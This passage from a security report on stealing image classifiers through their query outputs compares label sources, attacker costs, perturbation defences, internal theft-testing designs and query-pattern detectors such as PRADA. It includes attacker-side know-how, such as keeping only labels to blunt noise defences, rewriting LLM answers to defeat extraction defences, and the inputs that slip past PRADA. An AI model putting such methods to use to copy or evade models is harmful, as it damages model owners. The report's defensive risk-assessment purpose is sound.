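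Wu and colleagues report much larger effects for their matrix. The table shows the copy's accuracy for each amount of accuracy the owner gives up. "Similar images" are ImageNet photographs chosen to match the victim's classes.

| Victim's task | Attacker's images | No defence | 1 point given up | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | Unrelated | 85.17% | 61.79% | 52.91% | 42.21% |
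| **CIFAR-10** | Similar | 91.78% | 84.10% | 80.60% | 77.52% |
| **CIFAR-100** | Unrelated | 51.95% | 28.01% | 18.34% | 13.37% |
| **CIFAR-100** | Similar | 66.82% | 56.73% | 49.18% | 31.48% |
| **200 kinds of bird** | Unrelated | 48.93% | 19.10% | 15.79% | 13.11% |
| **200 kinds of bird** | Similar | 62.12% | 36.35% | 33.10% | 26.33% |

The defence works best against an attacker with unsuitable images, who was already the smaller threat. An attacker with similar images still made a copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.10% accuracy when the defence lowered the original's accuracy by one point. The strength of the effect is also uncertain. In another experiment with CIFAR-10 and unrelated images, the copy's accuracy fell to 32.41% while the original lost only about 1.5 points, whereas the table shows 42.21% for the same task with a loss of 5 points.

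The copies in these experiments learned from the altered probabilities without any correction. If the owner loses only one point of accuracy, the top label must still be right for nearly all normal inputs, so an attacker who keeps only the labels should avoid most of the damage. The labels may be less reliable for unrelated images, where the classifier is less certain and the matrix can more easily change the top class. The correction for noisy labels can also undo a fixed matrix if the attacker can estimate it. An owner considering this defence should first test it against attackers who keep only the labels and attackers who try to estimate the matrix.

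Altering the scores harms honest users in a way that the accuracy figures don't measure. One of the matrices for CIFAR-10 had a noise rate of 77%. The top class usually stayed the same, and accuracy fell by only 2.35 points, but a prediction that the classifier was sure of would keep only about 23% of its probability on average. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a doctor, or a company that blocks payments above a certain score, couldn't use such numbers. The owner can withhold the scores with almost no loss to customers who need only the decision. But if customers need reliable scores, altering them damages the product, and the owner will have to limit who can send queries and how many.

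## Deciding where human labels can fill the gaps

An attacker who can't get enough answers from the victim classifier can have people label examples instead. A person who labels a photograph "cat" produces the same kind of training label as a classifier does, and the classifier's owner can't ration or log it. Relying on people for every label would not be stealing, since developers ordinarily train competing models that way. Human labels matter to a risk assessment when they make up for classifier answers that are missing, distorted, rationed or expensive.

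### What people can supply besides labels

People can judge which inputs belong to the task. Someone who can't tell a benign growth from a malignant one can still see whether an image is a gallbladder ultrasound. Removing unsuitable inputs saves queries but seldom saves money. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, a price list from Amazon's cloud business, starts at $0.012 for one worker's judgement of one image, while AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.001 for a query to its image classifier. Sorting is therefore worthwhile only if something other than price limits the queries. Suppose one in five collected images suits the task and the service allows 1,000 queries a day. Paying people to sort 5,000 images costs $60, and the attacker then gets 1,000 useful answers that day instead of about 200.

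People can also work out what a copied model's outputs mean. A thief who has taken an image classifier's file from an app may find ten outputs with no names. The thief can run a few dozen photographs of known content through the model to see which output stands for which class. To do the same with an industrial fault detector, the thief would need an engineer and a recording of each fault.

An attacker can measure how good the copy is with a small set of human-labelled real inputs. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies of three CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion. One copy was 97.74% accurate on held-out generated images but 73.81% accurate on real ones, so an attacker who tested it only on generated images would have overestimated its accuracy on real images by about 24 percentage points. With 500 human-labelled real images, which would cost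 $20 at four cents a label, the attacker could have estimated that accuracy to within about four percentage points.

### Why human labels help accuracy more than fidelity

Human annotators try to give the true class, whereas a query returns whatever the victim classifier predicts. The difference matters only where the victim is wrong. Suppose that a person and a victim classifier both label 100 animal and vehicle photographs:

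| Photographs | Victim | Person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **85** | Right | Right | A cat that both call a cat |
| **5** | Right | Wrong | A deer that the person calls a horse |
| **8** | Wrong | Right | A cat that the victim calls a dog |
| **1** | Wrong | Wrong, same answer | A truck that both call a car |
| **1** | Wrong | Wrong, different answer | A frog that the victim calls a bird and the person calls a cat |

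The person is right about 93 photographs and the victim about 90, so the human labels are better for training an accurate model. But they agree with the victim on only 86 photographs and contain just one of its ten mistakes. A substitute trained on them can reproduce the other nine only by coincidence. An attacker who has both sets of labels can look for the victim's mistakes among the 14 photographs where the labels differ, nine of which the victim got wrong.

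Correcting doubtful labels has the same drawback. Suppose the victim is right about 95 inputs out of 100, and the owner replaces 20% of its answers with random other classes. The attacker then receives about 80 of the victim's real predictions. If a flawless annotator corrects every label, 95 of them match the victim's real predictions, so both accuracy and fidelity improve. But the annotator also removes the roughly four of the victim's five real mistakes that were still in the noisy answers, because they can't be told apart from the errors the owner added. An attacker who wants to evade the classifier would do better to repeat the queries, if the noise changes from one query to the next.

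An overall fidelity score can hide this loss. The table gives results from Oliynyk and colleagues, whose attacker queried each victim with 45,000 original images and trained a substitute with the same architecture on the hard labels.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's mistakes that the substitute shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleNet, a small network** | 91.76% | 90.27% | 90.61% | 359 of 824 |
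| **ResNet-34, trained from scratch** | 93.61% | 96.67% | 93.50% | 135 of 639 |
| **ResNet-34, pre-trained** | 97.14% | 96.49% | 96.84% | 147 of 286 |

A model that made no mistakes would agree with the victim only when the victim was right, so its fidelity would equal the victim's accuracy. That is slightly higher than the fidelity of any of these substitutes, even though the model would share none of the victim's mistakes. An owner who worries about evasion should therefore count shared mistakes separately.

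The second substitute was more accurate than its victim. It had the advantage of pre-training, and its labels were probably better than the victim's test accuracy suggests. The attacker's images came from the victim's own training set, and a network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so querying the victim with them returns labels close to the true ones.

Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. Two ResNet-18 substitutes of the second victim had almost the same accuracy, about 89%. The one trained on 5,000 of the victim's training images shared 229 of the victim's 639 mistakes. The other, trained on 45,000 images from a different collection, shared 276, though its larger number of queries may account for part of the difference. If an attacker wants to copy the victim's mistakes, human labels can't replace the victim's answers to unfamiliar inputs.

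### Soft, hard and true labels compared

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the victim's answers contain anything useful beyond the correct class. They gave an attacker part of the victim's training inputs and trained substitutes with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels. The substitutes reached nearly the same accuracy in all three cases and learned at about the same speed, so using the victim's answers did not save computing time. They conclude that the victim is only a source of labels, which an attacker could buy elsewhere.

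That conclusion is sound for an attacker who wants accuracy and already has suitable inputs. The experimental setup favours it, though, because the attacker again used the victim's own training inputs, and the victim's hard labels for those inputs must have been almost identical to the true labels. The comparison also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that true labels would work for an attacker who needs fidelity.

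Soft labels did help attackers with few real inputs. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker filled the rest of the query budget with other images.

| Share of the training data | Other images | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| **1%** | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| **10%** | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Human labels can replace the victim classifier's only for inputs that belong to the task. Nobody can say whether a picture of a house number is more like a frog or a lorry, but a classifier with those classes always returns a label. Human labels are therefore most useful to attackers who already have good data.

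### What a label costs

Shafran and colleagues also ask when stealing a model is cheaper than developing one. Let *n* be the number of inputs the developer needs, *p* the price of a label and *c* the cost of collecting an input, with the subscript *a* for the attacker's figures. Leaving out the cost of training, theft pays if

$$n\,(p+c) > n_a\,(p_a+c_a)$$

They apply this to CIFAR-10, whose 60,000 images anyone can collect almost for free. At $0.04 per label, labelling all of them costs $2,400. (The paper attributes this sum to Google Cloud at one point, but it is Amazon's price. Google's came to $2,000.) An attacker who uses DFME, the data-free attack described earlier, needs 20 million queries and no real images, so each query has to cost less than

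$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012$$

An attacker who sends only 3,000 in-distribution images, or 5% of the dataset, breaks even at $0.80 per query.

At AWS's list prices for its image classifier, which fall with volume, the 3,000 queries cost $3 and 20 million queries in one month cost $13,200. The $13,200 is five and a half times the labelling bill, so the data-free attack makes no financial sense here.

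The second comparison is less fair than it looks. It sets 3,000 labels against 60,000, although even a copy trained on 10% of the data was 16 points less accurate than the victim. An attacker deciding where to get labels should compare the price of the same number from each source:

| Source of labels | Price per image | 3,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud classifier** | $0.001 | $3 | $60 |
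| **Crowd label, at the price Shafran and colleagues used** | $0.04 | $120 | $2,400 |
| **Three crowd workers plus the platform's fee** | $0.066 | $198 | $3,960 |
| **The attacker's own staff, on the same platform** | $0.03 plus wages | $90 plus wages | $1,800 plus wages |

The last two rows use the rates in AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, a service through which people review machine predictions. At these rates, a query costs at most a fortieth as much as a human label. Shafran and colleagues suggest that crowd workers may be a cost-effective alternative to the victim for many tasks, including the usual research benchmarks, but their own labelling price doesn't support this if the victim's prices are close to those of an ordinary cloud service. To make querying as expensive as human labelling, the model's owner would have to charge at least four cents a query, which most customers wouldn't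 pay for simple image labels. Human labellers become the better choice when the victim limits queries, watches for suspicious ones or returns bad answers.

The crowd prices are also partly historical. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers paid workers for small tasks like these, closed permanently on 30 September 2026. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that it once connected more than 500,000 workers with such tasks. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* says that Ground Truth, the Amazon labelling service behind the $2,400 figure, stopped accepting new customers on 30 July. Other marketplaces remain, but an assessor should get a current quote for the specific task.

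### How often annotators are wrong

Human labels improve a substitute only if the people are right more often than the victim, and crowd workers often aren't. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers a base rate of three cents per ten images to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, and the resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10N. They also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow classes in 20 broader groups.

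| Labels | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, one worker** | 17% to 18% |
| **CIFAR-10, majority of three workers** | 9.03% |
| **CIFAR-100, broad group** | 25.60% |
| **CIFAR-100, exact class** | 40.20% |

Most of the CIFAR-10 victim models in this report misclassify 3% to 8% of test images. Replacing their answers with labels from single workers would make the training data less accurate, and so would using a vote of three workers. The images are 32 pixels wide, which makes them unusually hard for people, and workers would do better on full-sized photographs. Better-paid workers might also have been more careful. The base payment for all 150,000 labels was $450, plus bonuses for productive workers.

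If the workers had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the other classes, the vote would have been wrong for about 6% of images. It was wrong more often because the workers tended to mislabel the same images and give the same wrong answers. They often confused trucks with cars, for example, and in CIFAR-100 they mislabelled about a fifth of the snakes and worms as each other. A substitute learns patterns like these more readily than scattered errors. The correction methods for noisy labels described earlier also assume that the error rate depends only on the class, but Wei and colleagues found that human errors depend on the individual image as well.

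Unanimous answers were far more reliable than split votes. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and chose the correct label for 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for 0.48%, or about 240 images. When they disagreed, the vote was wrong about 21% of the time. An attacker can use agreement to decide which human labels to trust, without knowing any true labels.

This works only if the three answers come from three people, because agreement means very little if one person supplies them all. LeMagIT's *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites Canadian researchers who suggested in 2025 that 33% to 56% of accounts on the marketplace were puppets, which people ran alongside their main account to take on more work.

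### Mixing labels from people and machines

No published extraction attack appears to combine human labels with the victim's answers. The nearest experiment, in *The Dark Side* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2022), attacks a model that predicts where the wiring on a chip will be too crowded. The true answer comes from design software rather than people, but much like an expert's opinion, it takes a lot of time and resources to get. Producing one complete layout of a large chip can take more than a day, and producing 1,000 labelled examples would occupy dozens of machines for months.

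The team split 7,131 layouts from 74 designs into four separate parts. They trained the victim model on 40% with true labels, and gave the attacker another 40% without labels and 10% with true labels. The last 10% was the test set. The score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen crowded spot above a randomly chosen uncrowded one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Training labels | AUC |
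|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | True labels for 40% of the layouts | 0.806 |
| **Attacker without the victim** | True labels for 10% | 0.765 |
| **Attacker with the victim's answers** | The victim's labels for 40% | 0.796 |
| **Attacker with both** | The victim's labels for 40% and true labels for 10% | 0.811 |

Training on the victim's answers gave the attacker's model most of the victim's performance, and adding a small number of true labels made up the difference. Xie and colleagues stress that the last model beat the victim, but the margin is only 0.005, and the paper does not estimate chance variation. They also did not test adding another 10% of layouts with the victim's labels, so some of the improvement may come from more data rather than better labels. The experiment did not measure fidelity.

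The case for mixing human and victim labels otherwise rests on evidence from ordinary labelling, where companies routinely divide the work between people and models. In Amazon's Ground Truth, people label a first batch, and a model trained on their labels then labels the easiest images. People label another batch of the harder ones, and the cycle repeats. AWS describes a run on 1,000 bird pictures that took five rounds. According to AWS's *From Unlabeled Data to a Deployed Machine Learning Model*, labelling 1,000 images this way should cost about $200, or 20 cents each, because the workers had to draw a box around each object. These are a vendor's demonstrations of its own product, so they show how the division works but are weak evidence of how much it saves.

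An attacker with a query limit could keep the human labels on which everyone agrees and send the remaining inputs to the victim. With CIFAR-10N, that would mean about 30,000 human labels, of which fewer than 1% are wrong, and 20,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take 20 days instead of 50 and leave fewer queries in the provider's logs. It would not save money, because three judgements of each image at $0.012 each come to $1,800, whereas 50,000 queries cost $50. The method also suits only an attacker who wants an accurate model. An attacker who wants to evade the classifier is looking for inputs on which the victim disagrees with people, such as an image that everyone would call a cat but the victim calls a dog, and this method never sends those to the victim.

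### General-purpose models as annotators

Many supposedly human labels already come from AI. LeMagIT cites researchers in Lausanne who estimated in 2023 that AI had generated 33% to 46% of their Mechanical Turk results. The article links the marketplace's decline to generative AI, although Amazon gave no reason for its decision, and says vendors now encourage companies to use automatic annotation. This evidence is about who does the labelling and doesn't establish how accurate AI models are on a specialised task. They are likely to label animals much more accurately than vibration recordings.

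A general-purpose model has the same limitation as a human labeler: its labels are meant to be correct, so they don't reproduce the victim's mistakes. But its labels are much quicker to obtain than human ones, and the victim's owner never sees the requests. On an easy task, this approach can produce a fairly accurate substitute. In the Stable Diffusion experiment described earlier, the substitute was already about 80% accurate before the first query to the victim.

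An owner can measure this part of the risk in an afternoon by testing a general-purpose model on a few hundred inputs whose true classes are known and comparing its accuracy with the classifier's. If the two are close, a competitor can get labels from the general-purpose model instead, and limiting queries to the classifier will do little to stop the competitor from building its own. If the general-purpose model does badly, the classifier's answers are more useful to a thief.

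### Medical images

Human labels are a poor substitute for the victim's answers when even experts find the task difficult. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant, trained on 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker took frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, ignored the videos' own labels, and sent 5,000 frames to the victim for hard labels.

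The team's method, QueryWise, uses the almost 11,000 leftover frames. The attacker first trains an "anchor" model on the victim's answers. A second model then learns from those answers and from the anchor's predictions for the leftover frames, using only predictions made with at least 95% confidence. A slowly changing average of the second model's past versions supplies further labels, so the second model doesn't depend entirely on the anchor. These steps require no more queries and no work from a doctor.

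| | Accuracy | Malignant cases recognised | Other cases recognised as not malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% |
| **Best substitute, with QueryWise** | 77.05% | 90% | 76% |
| **Same network, without QueryWise** | 71.31% | 78.57% | 81.25% |
| **Radiologist A** | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% |
| **Radiologist B** | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% |

Raj and colleagues emphasise that the substitute was more accurate than the radiologists. Judging from the percentages, the test set had only about 120 images, so the substitute classified just eight or nine more images correctly than the better radiologist. It also raised more false alarms than either radiologist, and doctors normally have more information than a single ultrasound image.

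The radiologists' scores are better evidence of the value of human labels. An attacker who paid either of these two radiologists to label the 5,000 frames could expect about three labels in ten to be wrong. The victim would get about one in ten wrong if it did as well on the frames as on the test images. At one minute per frame, the labeling would also take 83 hours. Better labels would have to come from something other than the image, such as biopsies, which an attacker who has only anonymous videos can't order. Shafran and colleagues argue that attackers can buy labels elsewhere, but they also make an exception for medical data.

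The substitute was still 13 points less accurate than the victim and agreed with it on only 77.05% of the test images. Another copy reached 80.33% agreement but was less accurate, at 72.95%. Neither could replace the original, but the attacker got this far with 5,000 hard labels and no expert help, so the owner of a medical classifier can't rely on the shortage of experts for protection. That shortage makes the classifier's answers more valuable to a thief, which gives the owner more reason to control who can get them.

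## Testing a classifier's exposure to theft

Owners can find out most directly how well an outsider could copy their classifier by trying to copy it themselves. Published attack results can't replace this test, because each result depends on the classifier attacked and on what the researchers gave their attacker.

### Why nobody can rank the published attacks

In *I Stolenly Swear*, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on stealing image classifiers according to what the attacker knows. They distinguished four kinds of attacker data (original, problem-domain, unrelated or none), three kinds of output (labels, probabilities or explanations), and whether the substitute model has the victim's architecture. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. A quarter of them appeared in no paper, and more than half appeared in three or fewer. The most studied combination (unrelated images, labels only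 and a different architecture) appeared in at most 11.

They consider a comparison between attacks fair only when both use the same combination of image type and classifier output. Suppose one attack reaches 90% accuracy with original images and probabilities, and another reaches 85% with unrelated images and labels. The first attack's higher accuracy may be due entirely to its better data. Determining which method is better requires running both under the same conditions, against the same victim and on the same test set.

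Even two papers in the same combination may not be comparable, because the framework leaves out pre-training. Oliynyk and colleagues couldn't include it because only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the victim started from a pre-trained network, and only 18 state this for the substitute. Most papers also didn't define their attacker explicitly, so the team had to infer the attacker's knowledge from the experiments, and some experiments didn't match the attacker the paper had defined. Transferability scores are the hardest to compare, because larger changes to an image fool a classifier more easily, and the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12 papers that report these scores.

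The papers also cover few tasks. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of them and the harder CIFAR-100 in only 8. No paper tested an attacker who had both explanations and problem-domain or unrelated images, so the owner of a product that displays heat maps has no published result to consult on this kind of attack.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend the following practices to researchers:

- **Before the experiments:** state the attacker's data, outputs, architecture, pre-trained models and query budget. Check whether the attacker's data overlap with the victim's.
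- **During the experiments:** compare the attack only with others that make the same assumptions. Report accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's own accuracy. Leave standard test sets whole, and remove each part of the attack in turn to see what it contributes.
- **Afterwards:** try the attack on real services and against defences, publish failures as well as successes, release enough detail for others to repeat the work, and warn the owners of vulnerable products.

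Testing real services is difficult for outsiders, who may damage the owner's intellectual property and often can't measure the copy's accuracy because they don't have the original test data. An owner has neither problem, so most of these practices are easier to follow in an internal test.

### Planning an authorised test

The tester needs written permission from the model's owner, who may be a supplier, and from the cloud provider if the queries will run on its servers. The safest target is a separate installation that handles inputs and outputs exactly as the product does. A short run against the live product can then confirm that its query limits work. Every substitute model the test produces is a partial copy of the product, so the owner should store it as securely as the product and delete it after the test.

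The test should include one realistic attacker and one worst-case attacker:

| | Realistic attacker | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | The best inputs an outsider could collect | Real inputs that the developers kept out of training |
| **Outputs** | What the product displays | Everything it sends, including hidden scores |
| **Architecture** | Unknown, so the substitute uses a different one | The same as the victim's |
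| **Pre-trained model** | The best public one for this kind of input | The one the developers started from |
| **Query budget** | What one customer can send in a month | What several accounts, or a device at home, could send in a year |

If the realistic attacker gets a damaging copy, the owner already has a problem. If the worst-case attacker fails, ordinary query attacks are probably a small risk, provided the tester made a serious effort. If only the worst-case attacker succeeds, the tester can give the realistic attacker one advantage at a time. This may show, for example, that the attack succeeds once the attacker has the hidden scores, which the owner can remove.

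The worst-case attacker should query the victim with inputs it was not trained on. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that owners can use to test their models against theft and other attacks. All 20 victims trained for the paper classified their own training images with 100% accuracy, so querying them with those images would reveal none of their mistakes.

The team divided each collection into four separate parts to avoid mixing up its data: one to train the victim, one to test it, and two for the attacker. An owner needs a similar division, with a final test set that nobody uses for training, querying or tuning. The attacker also needs labelled inputs for tuning, and any labels that come from the victim should count towards the query budget.

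The final test set should stay the same for every query budget. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) queries the victim with a fraction of the held-out data and scores the copy on the rest. This keeps the query data separate from the test data, but changing the fraction also changes the test set, so part of any difference between budgets may come from the test images.

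In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used five budgets between 1,000 and 45,000 queries and scored every copy on the same 10,000 images. Testing several budgets shows where the attack stops improving and how good a copy an attacker can make within the product's query limit. This takes no more queries than testing the largest budget alone if the tester collects 45,000 answers once and trains the copies for the smaller budgets on subsets of them.

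### Two control models

A substitute's score means little unless the tester knows what score the attacker could have reached without querying the victim. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes an attack in which the victim was 85.72% accurate and the copy 34.69%, and concludes that such attacks can recover "meaningful functional behavior". That may be correct, but those two percentages can't establish it, because the victim contributed very little if the attacker could have reached 30% without sending a query.

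Every test should therefore include two control models, with the same architecture and starting point as the substitute.

The **true-label control** trains a second model on the same inputs as the substitute, but with correct labels instead of the victim's outputs. If this model does as well as the substitute, the victim's outputs helped the attacker no more than correct labels would have. Shafran and colleagues used this control and found that the victim's answers gave almost no advantage over true labels. The control is only possible for inputs that belong to the task, and the owner may have to pay someone to label them.

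The **no-victim control** uses whatever the attacker could have without access to the victim, such as a public model, a few free labels, or images from a generator. It shows the risk that would remain if the owner shut off all queries.

Fidelity needs controls as much as accuracy does. Liu and colleagues report that a copied clothing classifier agreed with its victim on 92.7% of test images, while a copied classifier of animals and vehicles agreed on 52.4%. They conclude that models trained on more complex data are harder to steal. However, the victims were 90.9% and 52.4% accurate, so a model that made no mistakes would have agreed with them almost exactly as often as the copies did. The attacker also had about 17,500 images of clothing but 3,250 of animals and vehicles. A true-label control for each task would have shown how much of the gap came from the theft and how much from the tasks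 and the amount of data.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's classifier recognises ten plant diseases in photographs with 91% accuracy. The realistic attacker collects 20,000 public photographs of sick plants and starts from a public network. For the true-label control, the company pays experts to label the same photographs. For the no-victim control, the company trains the same public network on 500 photographs whose captions name the disease. The final test set has 1,000 photographs.

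| Queries (invented) | Model | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | Substitute | 82% | 82.5% |
| | True-label control | 81% | 80.0% |
| **5,000** | Substitute | 86% | 87.0% |
| | True-label control | 85% | 83.0% |
| **20,000** | Substitute | 88% | 89.5% |
| | True-label control | 87% | 84.5% |
| **None** | No-victim control | 80% | 78.5% |

The substitute's 88% accuracy, within three points of the product's, overstates the theft, because the true-label control reached 87%. The victim's outputs therefore added little beyond what correct labels would have provided. The one-point difference may even be due to chance. If the substitute alone was right on 50 photographs and the control alone on 40, the gap of 10 would be normal even between two equally good models, since chance typically produces a gap of around √90, or 9.5. Training results also vary from run to run, which is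 why Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

The no-victim control was eight points worse than the substitute, so the attacker did benefit from getting 20,000 labels without paying anyone to make them. Those labels would have cost $800 at four cents each, or $20,000 at a dollar each if only a plant pathologist could provide them. That saving is roughly what the company would lose to a competitor in this case, and the company can compare it with the cost of tighter query limits.

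The conclusion is different for an attacker who wants to deceive the classifier. *Attackers Can Do Better* introduces a score called joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models classify correctly. Subtracting it from fidelity leaves the share on which both make the same mistake:

$$\text{Shared mistakes} = \text{Fidelity} - \text{Joint accuracy}$$

If joint accuracy is 85.0% for the substitute and 82.5% for the control trained on true labels, the substitute shares 45 of the victim's 90 mistakes and the control shares 20. This difference is too large to be due to chance. Training on the victim's outputs instead of true labels gave the substitute 25 more of the victim's mistakes but hardly improved its accuracy.

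### What happened when researchers reran published work

Existing software may let an owner test for only some published attacks. For *SoK*, Nayan and colleagues tried to reproduce published attacks and defences, then apply some of them to roughly 3,000 different models collected from Android apps. Two graduate students in cybersecurity had up to a week for each project. The team found public code for 10 of the 25 attacks in its tables and reproduced 8. It found code for 18 of the 25 defences and reproduced 16. Industry maintains six of those 16 projects, which probably helped.

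Attacks that use side channels or traffic inside the device had the lowest reproduction rate, with only 2 of 14 reproduced. Projects generally failed because of missing modules, dead download links or outdated software and hardware, and those more than five years old caused the most trouble. Failure to reproduce an attack within one week is therefore better evidence of problems with its code than of a flaw in the attack.

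Even the reproducible projects mostly failed on models from real apps:

| Project | What it does | In the original setting | On models from real apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSniffer** | Infers a model's layers from memory traffic | Worked | Failed because of incompatible log files |
| **DeepSteal** | Recovers weights by disturbing memory | Worked | Could not run, as the code supports only four outdated architectures |
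| **ML-Doctor** | Trains a substitute model on the victim's outputs | Worked | None of the eight models in its format would load |
| **Prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation** | Alter the victim's outputs | Worked, with little loss of accuracy for the owner | Failed because a required log file was missing |

The simplest methods did better. The tool that searches app packages for unprotected model files worked on the whole collection, and ordinary encryption worked on real model files.

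The team reports an accuracy of 92% to 94% for its ML-Doctor run in the original setting. This figure is probably fidelity rather than accuracy, because none of the 20 victim models in the original study was more than 91.6% accurate.

The team never managed to run a query attack on a real app's model, so these results don't show that real apps resist such attacks. File formats prevented it, but an owner who has the original model can avoid that problem. The basic attack is ordinary supervised training, so a developer who can train the product's model can also write the test without special software.

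Computing power shouldn't be an obstacle either. Nayan and colleagues estimate that the work of training a substitute grows in proportion to

$$m \times d \times e$$

where *m* is the number of queries, *d* the number of parameters and *e* the number of passes over the data. Training separate copies at 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 queries involves 81,000 examples per pass, so all five together take only 1.8 times as much work as the largest alone. An attacker can do this work on their own computer, so a slow device doesn't prevent it.

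The team also measured energy use before and after running each method. The reading rose from 0.70 to 33.81 joules for ML-Doctor and from 0.45 to 29.98 joules for DeepSniffer. Among the defences, prediction poisoning reached 33.47 joules, adaptive misinformation 29.24 and encryption only 3.28. A 15 watt-hour phone battery holds 54,000 joules, so even the largest reading is less than 0.1% of a full charge.

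These measurements are weak evidence for the team's view that a query attack would noticeably increase a device's power consumption. The paper doesn't say how many queries produced each figure, and the team used a measurement tool for Intel processors, which are rare in phones and small IoT devices. Before relying on power consumption as a warning sign, an owner should send 10,000 queries to the actual device and check whether the increase stands out from normal use.

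### Signs of a misleading test

An attack can look better than it is when test images also appear in the attacker's training set. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test images do, and the substitute model gets 98% of those right but only 80% of the others. The reported accuracy will be 83.6%, although 80% is the better estimate for new inputs. If the attacker's set also overlaps with the victim's training data, the test misdescribes the attacker, who is supposed to have only public images but has some of the originals. Searching for identical files won't find all the overlap, because cropping or resizing an image changes the file.

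An undisclosed pre-trained model can account for most of a test result. In the Stable Diffusion attack by Shi and colleagues, one of the substitute's scores fell from 81.8 to 47.9 when they skipped its first training stage, which used generated images. The test report should name every pre-trained model used, including any used to generate data, and describe its training data.

A single query count doesn't show how accuracy rose as the attack progressed. An attack that used 50,000 queries may have reached nearly the same accuracy after 15,000, so a limit of 20,000 would give little protection. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that researchers also sometimes confuse the query budget with the number of queries the attack needs. The total can also be too low if it leaves out failed attempts and queries used for tuning.

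A defence tested only against attackers who are unaware of it will usually look stronger than it is, as QUEEN did against a naive copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests defences for language models, whose answers are text, and includes attackers who adapt with a method that takes little extra work. The researchers collect the defended model's answers once, then paraphrase them or translate them into French and back. They train a new copy on the rewritten answers with the same settings as before, so any change in the copy must come from the rewriting. They also check whether the new copy is still useful, because rewriting can remove what the attacker wanted along with the defence.

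An owner can test a defended classifier in the same way without sending more queries. The owner stores the classifier's answers and trains one copy on the altered probabilities, another on the labels alone, and a third with a correction for noisy labels. This test covers only attackers who adapt after collecting the answers. An attacker who knows that a defence gives false answers to unusual inputs can avoid sending them, and the owner needs a new set of queries to find out how well that works.

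## Detecting query attacks and tracing stolen copies

If an owner's own test produces a damaging copy, the owner needs to know whether a customer could make one unnoticed. A single query rarely reveals an attack, because an attacker and an honest customer can send the same image. Detectors therefore examine many queries from one client and estimate whether an honest customer would have sent them. If detection fails, the owner may still be able to recognise the stolen copy later.

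### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the detector that most later work uses for comparison. For each new query, the model's owner records the distance to the most similar earlier query from the same client that received the same class. An honest client's distances tend to follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new inputs by altering old ones in fixed steps produces many almost equal distances, which form a spike.

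PRADA measures the fit to a bell curve with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

$$W=\frac{\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,d_{(i)}\Big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here *d*<sub>(1)</sub> to *d*<sub>(*n*)</sub> are the distances in ascending order, *d̄* is their mean, and the *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are fixed constants that describe a perfect bell curve. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit that curve well. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it removes outliers and raises an alarm if *W* is below a threshold, which the owner sets using traffic from honest users.

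The team tested PRADA on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. Most of the attacks queried real images first, then altered versions of them. On digits, PRADA caught two of these attacks after 120 and 130 queries without a false alarm. But after the first 100 queries, which were real images, the better of the two substitutes already agreed with the victim on 82.9% of test images, so even an early alarm does little good for a classifier this easy to copy.

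PRADA had more trouble with traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 let it catch that attack after 440 queries, but it then often flagged simulated cars that sent 30 pictures of the same sign as they approached it. Those pictures are close to each other and far from pictures of other signs, so the distances between these honest queries don't follow a bell curve either.

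PRADA is worse at detecting attackers who send ordinary photographs, because these attackers don't make each image from the previous one. *D-ADD* (2025) describes PRADA as insensitive to Knockoff Nets and to the data-free attacks DFME and DFMS.

### How hard the inputs are

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) measures how difficult a client's inputs are for the classifier, without needing their true labels. The owner saves snapshots of the classifier during training and runs every query through them. An input is easy if even the earliest snapshot gives it the final label, and hard if the label keeps changing until late in training. If five snapshots label an image "dog, cat, cat, cat, cat", its difficulty is 1, because the label settles one snapshot after the first.

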